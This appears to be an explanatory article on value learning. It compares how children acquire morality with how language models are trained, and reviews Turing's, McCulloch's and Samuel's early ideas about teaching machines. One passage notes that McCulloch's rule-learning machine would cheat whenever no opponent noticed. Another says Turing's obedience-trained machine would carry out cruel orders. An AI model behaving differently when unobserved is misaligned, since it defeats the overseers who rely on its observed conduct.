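# Whether and how fast machines can acquire human values through training and teaching

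## What does it mean for a machine to acquire human values, and how is its speed measured?

Value learning is any process by which a machine comes to represent or act on people's values by using evidence about people rather than hand-written rules. The evidence may be a record of what people did, their verdicts on a machine's answers, or principles they have stated. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, divides the task into first learning human values and then acting in accordance with them. Most current work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

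How quickly a machine can acquire human values depends on what counts as a value, what counts as having learned one, and whether speed is measured in days, human effort or something else.

### Preferences, norms and values

A preference is an ordering of options, as when someone would rather have tea than coffee. Economists and many AI researchers treat preferences as basic because an observer can infer them from choices. If the preferences are consistent enough, a utility function, which gives every option a number, can represent them all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that such an ordering contains very little information, because it records that one option ranks above another but not why.

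*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines values as what people care about, and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. A guest can take off his shoes at the door because the house expects it (a norm) without caring about shoes. Choices can reflect both, along with habit, impulse and addiction. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Yet work on aligning AI with people rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

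One common view is that values are stable preferences. This view is attractive because researchers can test for stability. A ranking has to be transitive, so if lying is worse than disloyalty and disloyalty is worse than rudeness, then lying is worse than rudeness. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing five language models pairs of short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing and asking which was worse. They used six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 8 sets passed when the test required a probability of at least 90% for the choice that the ranking implied. Swapping which story came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons.

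When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, much like the one most people give, with physical harm as the worst offence. But that clarity came mostly from the averaging, and for three of those models the average ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. The test used the first word of each model's response, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it may understate how well the models do when they reason first. People are also sensitive to the order of questions, although their moral judgements have passed comparable tests of transitivity.

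Sotala thinks that preferences, stable or not, are the wrong place to start. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In a children's task known as Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, so a record of their choices would show a preference for fewer treats. His third case comes from American law, which once gave landowners unlimited control of everything above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Working out what to do about aeroplanes required some idea of what the ownership was for, as well as the knowledge that landowners preferred it to be unlimited.

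His own definition borrows from the theory of reinforcement learning, which separates reward from value. Reward is the immediate signal, such as food or pain. A value function assigns each situation *s* a number for the rewards that one can expect to follow from it, roughly

V(*s*) = expected total of future rewards, starting from *s*.

Sotala proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function. They are concepts that group together situations in which a person has found reward, and they carry a good or bad feeling that shifts with context. On this account, a child whom adults praise for sharing could come to feel warmly about sharing itself and keep the feeling after the praise stops. The definition allows a person's values to change and to conflict with each other. Sotala admits that it is unfinished, because it makes no new testable predictions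 and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

If values are stable preferences, a machine has to recover a ranking, but if Sotala is right, it has to recover the concepts and feelings from which people produce rankings, including rankings of things that do not exist yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are closer to Sotala's view. In their model, people judge options by several distinct values and weigh those values against each other where they can before deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails, so a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may have values but no settled preference to discover.

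The second kind of account is more useful for a machine that will face new situations, because a list of past rankings gives no guidance beyond the list. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, defines a value as an outcome paired with the judgement that the person *would* make on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about. No one can demonstrate all of their values through behaviour, so the machine must predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

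### Three different achievements

"The machine has learned our values" can describe three different achievements, and an example about a surprise party shows how they differ. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, gives this example in its account of a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. Suppose Anna is planning a surprise party on Saturday for her husband Ben, and an AI assistant handles messages for both of them.

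**Predicting human judgements.** A researcher asks the assistant whether most people would forgive Anna's lie. It answers yes, and a survey agrees.

**Acting well in familiar cases.** Ben asks the assistant what is happening on Saturday, the day of his surprise party. The assistant was trained on many examples of surprise parties, and it keeps the secret.

**Being guided by the values in new cases.** Ben mentions that he is about to buy a non-refundable ticket to visit his sick father, since Saturday is free. Nothing in the assistant's training resembled this. If the assistant has learned only to keep parties secret, it lets him buy the ticket. If it responds to what made the secret acceptable, which is that it was harmless and for Ben's sake, it asks him to hold off and warns Anna at once.

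Whether a machine is guided by a value, in this sense, depends on which features of a situation change its conduct. The machine does not have to feel anything. Sotala's definition includes feelings, but as part of what the machine has to learn about people.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal reason not to infer that a model can apply a moral principle from its ability to predict people's judgements, or vice versa. Predicting judgements means estimating P(*j* | *q*, π), the probability that a population π gives judgement *j* on question *q*. Applying a moral principle means producing a judgement together with a valid argument from the principle to the relevant facts of the case. A model can match the population's answers without any valid argument, and it can argue validly from a principle that the population rejects. For instance, a questionnaire might show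 that a model treats harm as important, but a utilitarian who adds up harms and a Kantian who refuses to use anyone as a mere means would both pass it and still disagree about what to do.

The *Nature* paper similarly distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter). Changing one detail of a case at a time tests for competence. The verdict should depend on whether the lie protects a party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the worry behind such tests, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

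Developers have begun to state the third achievement as their goal. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, describes "good values" as real care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it. Anthropic wants Claude to act well in situations that rules fail to anticipate, but concedes that training is imperfect and that Claude may not live up to the document. Experiments are needed to determine whether models that can predict human judgements also act on them.

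### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units linked by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths in stages.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The model acquires most of its information about human life here, including what people praise and condemn, before anyone tries to make it behave in a particular way.

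Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants a tactful assistant might collect tactful replies and train the model to produce more like them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's judgements or, for a sum or computer code, from an automatic check.

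Generalisation is how a learner behaves in cases that were not in its training. Ben's plane ticket is a test of it. Good generalisation is hard to confirm in a model trained on much of the internet, because a case that looks new to the tester may closely resemble one in the pretraining text.

### Training and teaching

All the stages above are training, meaning that examples and scores adjust the learner's behaviour, whatever their source. Teaching adds a teacher who already knows the lesson and either chooses the examples or explains the lesson. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) contrasts ordinary machine learning, where the learner looks for a rule that fits the given data, with machine teaching, where the teacher starts with the rule and looks for the best data to teach it.

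The paper's standard illustration is a cut-off point on a line. Suppose a social norm sets how many minutes late a dinner guest must be before he owes the host an apology. The cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 64, and in this social circle it is 20. The learner knows there is a single cut-off but not where it is.

Suppose a learner must work out that guests have to apologise if they are at least 20 minutes late. A learner who watches dinners at random must see both a guest who is 19 minutes late and need not apologise and one who is 20 minutes late and must. If 64 possible delays are equally common, this takes 96 dinners on average. In general, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) gives the same rate. A learner who can ask questions needs only six, because each answer halves the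 range, starting with questions about 32 minutes and then 16. A teacher needs to show only the 19-minute and 20-minute examples.

Reducing the examples from 96 to two depends on generous assumptions. The teacher must know exactly where the cut-off falls and how the learner will interpret the examples. For most values, nobody can state the cut-off, and people disagree about where it is. The learner also had to know beforehand that there was only one cut-off and that it depended on minutes. Without that knowledge, two examples would have taught him almost nothing.

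### Four measures of speed

**Elapsed time** is the most natural measure and the easiest to misread, because computers can work in parallel. Ten thousand processors running for 73 days do as much work as one processor would in 2,000 years.

**The number of human inputs** is how many demonstrations, judgements or explanations people have to supply. It matters most to whoever is paying for them. Its weakness is that the inputs are unequal, since a click on the better of two answers and a page of careful reasons each count as one.

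Measuring **information in bits** corrects for that. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. The dinner norm has 64 possibilities, so it takes six bits. The questioner got them from six answers at one bit each. The teacher's pupil got the same six bits from two examples, because the teacher's choice of 19 and 20 carried the information. An answer provides fewer bits the more the learner expects it, so one he already thought 99% likely provides only about 0.015 of a bit.

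**Total experience** counts all the learner's experience plus whatever knowledge it started with. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that any fair measure of learning ability must account for both, since unlimited prior knowledge or practice can produce high skill in a system that barely generalises. Suppose a second guest has been to hundreds of dinners in neighbouring towns and is already sure that the cut-off lies between 15 and 22 minutes. That leaves eight possibilities, so three questions are enough. He needs half as many questions as the first guest to learn the local norm, but his total experience is much greater because it includes the earlier dinners.

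Language models are an extreme case of the second guest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. This is very fast learning if we count only the fine-tuning examples. But pretraining had already supplied what the report describes as "billions or trillions" of examples, which is at least a million and possibly over a billion times as many. Stronger models also generated the 1,000 examples, so their training should be counted in some way too. The 1,000 examples taught general ability, and how many it takes to teach a value is a separate question. The answer will depend on which of the three achievements one tests for.

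The same way of counting training time applies when machines are compared with people. A child's moral upbringing takes years, but comparing those years with an afternoon of fine-tuning includes the child's whole education and only the last stage of the machine's.

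## How long does a human moral upbringing take, and what does it consist of?

By about age three, children judge that hurting people is wrong, but their moral reasoning keeps developing into adulthood. A moral upbringing therefore takes from three years to more than twenty, depending on how much of this development a machine would have to match.

### From infancy to adulthood

The earliest claimed sign of morality comes before a child's first birthday. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants aged six to ten months a circle with eyes that kept failing to climb a slope. In some scenes a triangle joined the circle and they went up to the top together, and in others a square joined it and they went down. The infants later tended to reach for the triangle. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, doubts that the infants were judging character. The climb ended in an attractive bounce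 and the descent in a collision, so they may simply have liked the bounce. Only 37% of the experiments that other researchers ran found the same preference.

Behaviour after the first birthday is easier to interpret. Work by Felix Warneken, Michael Tomasello and others shows that one-year-olds help strangers with no obvious benefit to themselves, and that three-year-olds share the reward for a joint task equally with their partner. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports that hitting, biting and kicking increase in the first half of the second year and then decline. By age three, children say such acts are wrong.

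By three or four, children separate moral rules from conventions. They think wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the school allows it, but that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if everyone agrees to allow it. The psychologist Jean Piaget had put the start of moral development at about seven, when children learn games with rules, but Macmillan's *Moral Development*, a textbook chapter, says both the games and the morality appear much earlier.

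Children take longer to learn how much to favour family over strangers, or themselves over others, and societies differ on this. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, note that children show the separate principles early but only later combine them as their culture does. The best-known evidence on adolescence comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed the same American boys about moral dilemmas every few years for two decades. In their teens they relied less on reward and punishment and more on what other people and society expected, and their reasoning was still changing in their twenties and thirties. Kohlberg measured the reasons they gave, which may differ from how they behaved.

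Adults revise their values too. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades and across many age groups, so the change cannot have come mainly from one generation replacing another.

### Counting the corrections

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that guilt about harming others begins in "discipline encounters", in which a parent tries to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. Hoffman (2000) recalls in *From Discipline to Internalization* that in his 1963 study of preschoolers, the average encounter took two or three attempts, and the children complied in over 80% of encounters. He describes the encounters as frequent, and popular accounts credit him with a figure of one every six to nine minutes between the ages of two and ten.

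If a child spends six hours a day with a parent, that rate produces 40 to 60 encounters a day, or roughly 117,000 to 175,000 over eight years. The six hours are a guess, and twelve would double the total.

Dahl's recordings support a rate of this size, at least for younger children. An observer filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and returned to most of them at 19 and 24 months. The mothers intervened 1,861 times, or 10.3 times an hour. Every child had an older sibling present and the visits included a meal, so the rate may be higher than in an ordinary hour. *Is It Time for “Time-In”?* reports that parents correct children more and more often through the first year and into toddlerhood, so the rate also can't be applied to a whole childhood.

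In Dahl's recordings, 56% of these corrections were about inconvenience, such as spilled food, and 38% were about the child's own safety. Only 6.4% were moral corrections, about harming someone else. These occurred about twice every three hours, which at six hours a day is four a day, or about 12,000 over eight years. The true number for physical harm is probably lower, because children hit less as they grow. But the estimate leaves out corrections for lying, cheating and breaking promises, which toddlers are barely capable of.

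Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations, about as often for harm as for anything else. At that rate, a childhood would include about 5,000 explained corrections about harm. Of the explanations for why the child should not hurt someone, 63% mentioned the harm to the other person.

The corrections also differed in firmness. When a child hurt someone, 90% of the mothers' commands were direct orders, compared with 73% when the child was only making a mess. Mothers gave way or compromised in 2.5% of situations where a child hurt someone and 10.3% of those where a child made a mess. Dahl suggests that this firmness helps children see which rules matter most. A toddler who bites his sister feels no pain himself, as he would if he fell off a sofa, so he depends on other people's reactions to learn that biting is bad. The children seemed to notice the difference, because they obeyed the first intervention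 more often when they had hurt someone (59%) than when they had made a mess (46%).

Corrections are only part of the teaching. Hoffman himself lists affection, play, explanations of the world and, above all, the parents' example. Children can learn the consequences of cruelty from stories, without anyone being hurt, and they learn things no parent planned to teach when a playmate they have cheated storms off. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think that young children get most of their moral evidence from reward and punishment and from watching adults decide and judge, and that adults rarely state the principles behind what they do.

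Heyes adds that adults also teach without meaning to. She imagines a Hindu child who is working out whom to bow to. If people look pleased when he bows to an elder and turn away when he bows to a tall classmate, he learns from their reactions. The rough count of 12,000 includes only deliberate corrections, so it is far too low as a count of all the moral evidence a child receives.

### How people work out what a rule covers

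Most deliberate corrections contain little information. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research showing that when parents do give young children moral instructions, they usually say "no!" or "don't!" A girl whose father tells her off for pushing a boy off a swing has to work out the rule herself. It might only forbid her to push people, or it might also require her to stop other children from pushing. It might protect everyone or only smaller children.

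In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols, Kumar and colleagues studied how people fill these gaps. They gave people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asked which other cases broke it. The examples showed a person doing something that caused an outcome, according to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments. People extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for this.

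Nichols explains the result by the size principle, which says that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities is the most probable, other things being equal. May illustrates it with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than five. Every die in the set could have done this, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to have done it as the ten-sided one. In general, if a hypothesis *h* allows size(*h*) equally likely observations, the probability of seeing *n* particular ones is

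P(data | *h*) = (1 / size(*h*))ⁿ.

The same reasoning applies to the swing. A rule against pushing covers fewer situations than a rule against both pushing and letting others push. If the wider rule were in force, the girl would expect to hear complaints about both. When she hears complaints only about pushing, each one makes the narrower rule more probable, so she can learn what the rule leaves out without being told.

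Partington and colleagues tested the principle on how people judge whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, who in most versions belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each described as breaking a rule. The experimenters varied the size of that group. If the rule applied to everybody, four violations in a row from the same group would be a suspicious coincidence when that group was a small minority, but unremarkable when it made up most of the island.

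Adults responded as the principle predicts. They applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the violators came from a 20% minority, 39% when the groups were equal, and 48% when the violators came from an 80% majority. In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds showed a similar pattern, applying the rule to everyone in 24% of the usable trials in the minority version and 55% in the majority version. Five- and six-year-olds applied it to everyone about 60% of the time in both versions. The ability to infer how widely a rule applies may therefore develop several years after the first moral judgements.

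However, people were much less sensitive to the evidence than the formula implies. If the narrow and wide rules start out equally likely, four violations from a 20% minority favour the narrow one by 625 to 1, and an ideal learner would almost never apply the rule to the other group. Adults did so more than a quarter of the time. Partington and colleagues infer that people start out expecting rules to apply widely. But no single expectation fits both adult results, since it would have to favour the wide rule by about 240 to 1 in the minority version and by only about 2 to 1 in the majority version. People seem to adjust in the right direction, but much less than an ideal learner would. The rule was also about ribbons, which matter less to people than whether someone gets hurt.

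One example is enough only for a learner who already expects certain kinds of rule. Ayars and Nichols showed that such expectations can come from experience. They taught one group of participants three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and another group three rules that prohibited only producing it. When both groups then met a new rule, those who had learned the first kind were more likely to think that it also prohibited allowing the outcome. In a second study, three rules of that kind had a stronger effect than one. Psychologists call such an expectation about rules in general an overhypothesis. A child who has learned many rules against *doing* things could form one, and would then need very little evidence to interpret the next rule.

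May mainly criticizes Nichols for relying too heavily on what adults tell children. People keep learning morality all their lives. They imitate people they trust, and they change their minds when they notice inconsistencies in their own views. Both look quite different from working out a rule's scope from examples. May also notes that many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so the theory has to explain wide rules as thoroughly as narrow ones.

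### Why general principles make later cases cheap

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of a learner who forms general expectations of this sort about how people treat each other. The model is Bayesian, meaning the learner starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and raises it when the hypothesis predicts what happens. It is also hierarchical, meaning the learner forms beliefs at several levels at once, about individuals and the groups they belong to.

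The model begins with how one person values another. Suppose an outcome gives each person *j* an amount of welfare *R*ⱼ. A selfish person *i* considers only *R*ᵢ. A person with some concern for others considers

*U*ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) *R*ᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *R*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone else, γᵢ says how much *i* cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ says how much *i* cares about *j* in particular. People usually choose the option with the higher expected *U*, with some random error.

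The learner could try to estimate every αᵢⱼ separately. A society of 20 people has 380 of them, and a society of 1,000 has 999,000. A newcomer to the group of 20 would add 40 more, and nothing the learner already knew would help estimate them.

The next step avoids this by deriving the αs from six principles, which concern oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. Each person gives each principle a weight, and αᵢⱼ is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to the pair, plus a term φᵢⱼ for any special attachment. With twenty people, the principles require only 120 weights. If Leila has seen her neighbour Tom give up a day's pay to drive his sister to hospital, and Tom's brother later moves to town, she can guess how Tom will treat him before seeing them together.

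At the top level, the learner assumes that the weights of people in one group cluster around an average, and estimates that average along with the individual weights. When Leila meets a stranger from Tom's community, she starts from what is typical there. What she observes about one person improves her estimates for all the others, so later cases need less evidence than earlier ones. Researchers call this "the blessing of abstraction".

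In simulations with 20 people in two groups, the learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, each with its own combination of people and stakes. Like a child, it mostly saw decisions by its own family and group. It soon estimated those people's values well but remained very uncertain about the other group's. It was also slow to work out who exchanged favours with whom, because such relationships were rare and it could not observe them directly.

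These simulations show that a learner *could* acquire such values from scattered observations, but not that children do. The simulated learner started with the six principles, information about who was related to whom, and a way to put everyone's gains and losses on a single scale. A child also has to learn at least some of this.

Knowing other people's values is different from holding them, and in the model a child comes to hold some values of her own through a separate process. She starts with a strong attachment to a caregiver and moves her weights towards the caregiver's. If these include concern for the group, she begins to value its other members and to adopt some of their values. Her weights can also change to fit her feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and this conflicts with the values Huck grew up with. He can resolve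 the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group, which benefits many people besides Jim. This could explain how one friendship sometimes changes values established over years of upbringing. It resembles May's account of how Americans came to accept gay people after learning that their own relatives and friends were gay.

### The dispute over innate preparation

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that children are born with a moral grammar, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory that they are born with a grammar for language. He relies on the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which holds that what children hear is too limited to account for what they come to know. Children recognise duties to rescue people and prohibitions on unreasonable risk, and they distinguish harm that someone intends from harm that someone merely foresees. Parents hardly ever teach these distinctions,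 so Mikhail concludes that much of this grammar must be innate.

Nichols replies that there is more evidence than there seems to be, because a learner who uses the size principle also learns from the absence of complaints. This weakens the nativist argument for some distinctions, including the one between doing and allowing. But Nichols's learner starts with the concepts of an agent, a cause, an intention and a violation, and with a short list of candidate rules. A nativist can fairly ask where those came from. The experiments don't settle this, because the participants were adults, or children of at least five who had already learned many rules.

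Heyes disputes the evidence for innate morality. She thinks psychologists are too quick to treat early behaviour as innate, given how fast infants learn. For example, newborns cry when they hear crying, but they cry more at recordings of their own cries than at those of another newborn. This suggests that they have learned to connect the sound with their own distress, rather than that they are born with empathy. Adults' emotional responses can also change. In one experiment, people smiled while they saw someone grimace, or grimaced while they saw someone smile. After only 16 such occasions, they were more likely to grimace at a smile and smile at a grimace.

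Heyes's alternative gives a large role to culture, by which she means information that people inherit from each other through social contact. Because of culture, learners don't have to rediscover what earlier generations found out. For example, children in West Africa learn from adults how to remove the poison from bitter cassava, and someone who looked for the method alone would probably die before finding it. Moral norms could work similarly, with each generation passing on rules that took many lifetimes to develop. Heyes says she set out to learn whether morality is a cultural product of this kind and has so far failed, partly because researchers know too little about children's daily experiences.

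Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take a position between these two. They suggest that people are born inclined to give some weight to others' welfare, and that children learn how much weight to give each kind of person. They leave open whether sensitivity to the six principles is innate or learned.

The answer affects how much training a machine would need. If Mikhail is right, evolution supplies the structure of human morality and childhood lessons only fill in the local details, so the years from birth to adulthood understate the total experience behind it. A machine without that structure would need far more evidence than a child gets, unless its designers built the structure in. If Heyes is right, a machine with strong general learning abilities could learn moral norms without a built-in moral grammar, as long as it had access to people who already have those norms or to a record of what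 they know. Similarly, a child can learn to read aloud only from someone who can read.

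## What did Turing, McCulloch and Wiener expect from machines that are taught?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine like a child, with a teacher and a long course of lessons. Over the next fourteen years the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Norbert Wiener described other ways to teach machines. Estimates from this period of how long teaching would take range from a single day to a whole childhood, largely because some were for learning a skill and others for acquiring an entire adult mind.

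### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He also agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. For example, a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green has no rule for a faulty traffic light that shows both.

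Turing listed three things that shape an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. He suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

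He gave no calculation for this. It is also an estimate of work, not of computing time, and a faster machine doesn't shorten the time a teacher needs to explain something. Turing noted that computer parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a safety margin, not as a reason to expect a quicker education.

The true figure could be higher. Turing expected the first child machine to be a poor one, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and teach the next one. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, but thought it would be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. Still, every failed design would use up some teaching. Turing's plan also covers the child program and its education but leaves out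 the "other experience". This is a serious gap for morality, since so much of what children learn comes from outside deliberate lessons.

The figure could also be lower. Proudfoot's *Child machines* quotes Turing's hope for "a sort of snowball effect", in which the more a machine has learned, the more easily it learns other things. Turing also expected punishment to become unnecessary once the machine had learned that a schoolmaster's anger comes before the cane, because the anger alone would then be enough.

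Turing's own experiment was less encouraging. According to Proudfoot, Turing started with a machine with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. No suitable computer was available, so he worked through the steps on paper. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and Turing admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child.

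### How much a reward can teach

Turing also explained why teaching by rewards and punishments alone is slow. These signals work like the scores in reinforcement learning, and the machine doesn't have to feel anything. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, *N* rewards and punishments give the pupil at most about *N* bits of information.

Turing gave the example of a child learning "Casabianca", a poem by Felicia Hemans about a boy who stays at his post on a burning ship. If the child could discover the text only through a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", he would "probably feel very sore indeed" by the time he could recite it.

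We can work out how sore. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 possible symbols. A pupil with no idea which comes next can halve the possibilities with each question, so he needs about

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 answers per character.

The poem has forty lines and roughly 1,200 characters, which would require about 5,700 answers. About half of them would be "no", so the child would receive about 2,850 blows.

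A pupil who knows English can do much better, because he can often guess what comes next. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how much this helps by having a reader guess passages one character at a time. When the reader had seen the previous 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the guesses that each character carried about one bit of new information (between 0.6 and 1.3 bits).

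At one bit per character, "Casabianca" takes about 1,200 answers instead of 5,700. The true number would be a little higher, since Shannon found poetry harder to predict than ordinary prose. Even so, the pupil needs nearly four-fifths fewer answers, but only because he has already learned English, just as the dinner guest relies on earlier experience.

The same arithmetic applies to moral corrections. The rough estimate for an American childhood was 12,000 corrections about harming others. If each were a bare "no", together they would carry at most about 12,000 bits, enough to spell out "Casabianca" twice to a pupil who knows no English. Turing's limit is only approximate, because a pupil can also learn from not being punished, as Nichols's learners do. But unless human morality can be described very briefly, children must get most of it in some other way or have it from the start.

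Turing's solution was to add an "unemotional" channel, language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some simple language, then use those orders to do most of the teaching. "Do your homework now" has 20 characters, so it conveys up to 95 bits to a pupil who can't predict English and about 20 to one who can, while a blow conveys at most one.

Turing sketched how a machine with built-in logic might respond when its teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine stores the fact that the teacher said this, along with the statement that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the order itself, and it is built to carry out any order it derives this way.

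This teaches obedience quickly, but the machine learns nothing about why homework matters and would carry out a cruel order just as readily. Turing's conversation test would not reveal the problem, because a machine only has to predict the moral answers a person would give, not act on them.

Turing also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine, although the teacher might be able to predict some of its behaviour. This is a real handicap in teaching values, because the teacher can't tell from good conduct what the machine has learned.

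### McCulloch's ethical robots

In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, which he first presented in 1952, McCulloch (1956) asked whether a machine could learn how to behave without a teacher or a list of rules. He imagined a chess machine with two built-in drives, one to play and one to win. Each drive is a feedback circuit that, like a thermostat, acts to close the gap between the present situation and a target.

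Nobody tells this machine the rules of chess, but its opponents refuse to play unless it follows them. At first it moves almost at random, and if it moves a rook diagonally, for example, the opponent leaves. The machine remembers its moves and what followed, and it gradually stops making the moves that end games early. McCulloch thought a beginner could even learn what winning is this way, if opponents quit when he made too many losing moves.

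An opponent who either stays or leaves gives the machine at most one bit of information per move, so by Turing's reasoning it would learn slowly from this alone. But the machine also receives its opponents' moves, which are all examples of legal play. McCulloch didn't estimate how long learning would take, but he cited an estimate that a machine able to learn chess by playing would need to store about 10¹³ bits, ten thousand times as much as Turing had allowed for conversation.

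McCulloch called this machine "ethical", because it learns its conduct by associating with others. He called a machine "moral" if its designers had programmed the rules into it, and compared it to a person who has received a religion from tradition. He also described a "naturally virtuous" machine, whose parts are connected so that it can only play by the rules. He thought people were a mixture of all three, because they have some instincts as mammals, their families and instructors instil other behaviour, and they have to work out the rest by living in a changing society.

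The ethical machine can learn Go, checkers or whatever else its society plays, but it can never be certain of the rules, because a single game can refute a rule that every earlier game supported. In chess, it will probably conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, and then be proved wrong when an opponent castles, a legal move of the king and a rook together. If its opponent cheats consistently, the machine will take the cheating to be one of the rules. A machine that learned human conduct in this way would learn people's bad habits along with their good ones.

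The machine learns norms rather than values. It follows the rules so that others will keep playing, and nothing in its design would stop it from cheating if it found a way that no opponent noticed. McCulloch called the basis of this conduct "enlightened selfishness" and admitted that it falls short of Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means. He also limited the argument to two players, because with three, any two can combine against the third.

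McCulloch also worried that some values may not fit on a single scale. He cited animal psychologists who had deprived male rats of food and sex. The rats preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding an electric shock, and avoiding a shock to food. No set of numbers can represent these choices, since food would have to score higher than itself. McCulloch showed that a nervous system of six cells could produce circular preferences like these if each of three circuits inhibited the next. He saw no reason to think evolution would favour consistent preferences over circular ones.

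Groups can have circular preferences even when each member is consistent. In McCulloch's example, three people hold an election in which only two of them may stand. Each person ranks themselves first, then the neighbour on their right, then the neighbour on their left. Suppose Ida has Joe on her right, Joe has Kim on his right, and Kim has Ida on hers. If Ida stands against Joe, Kim casts the deciding vote for Ida. In the same way, Joe beats Kim and Kim beats Ida, so the winner depends entirely on which two stand.

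Circular preferences matter for any machine that learns by asking people which of two options is better and then gives each option a score, as much of the training of language models now does. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores will fail to match at least one of those choices. Some circles may be mistakes that people would correct if they noticed them, and a machine that removed these might help them. But it could not tell from the choices alone whether a circle was a mistake or a real conflict of values.

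### Ten hours to beat the programmer

By the end of the 1950s there was a working program to argue about. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written it to play checkers. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains that the program looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, roughly

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆.

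Each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and each *w* was that feature's weight. The program selected its 16 features from a list of 38 that Samuel had written.

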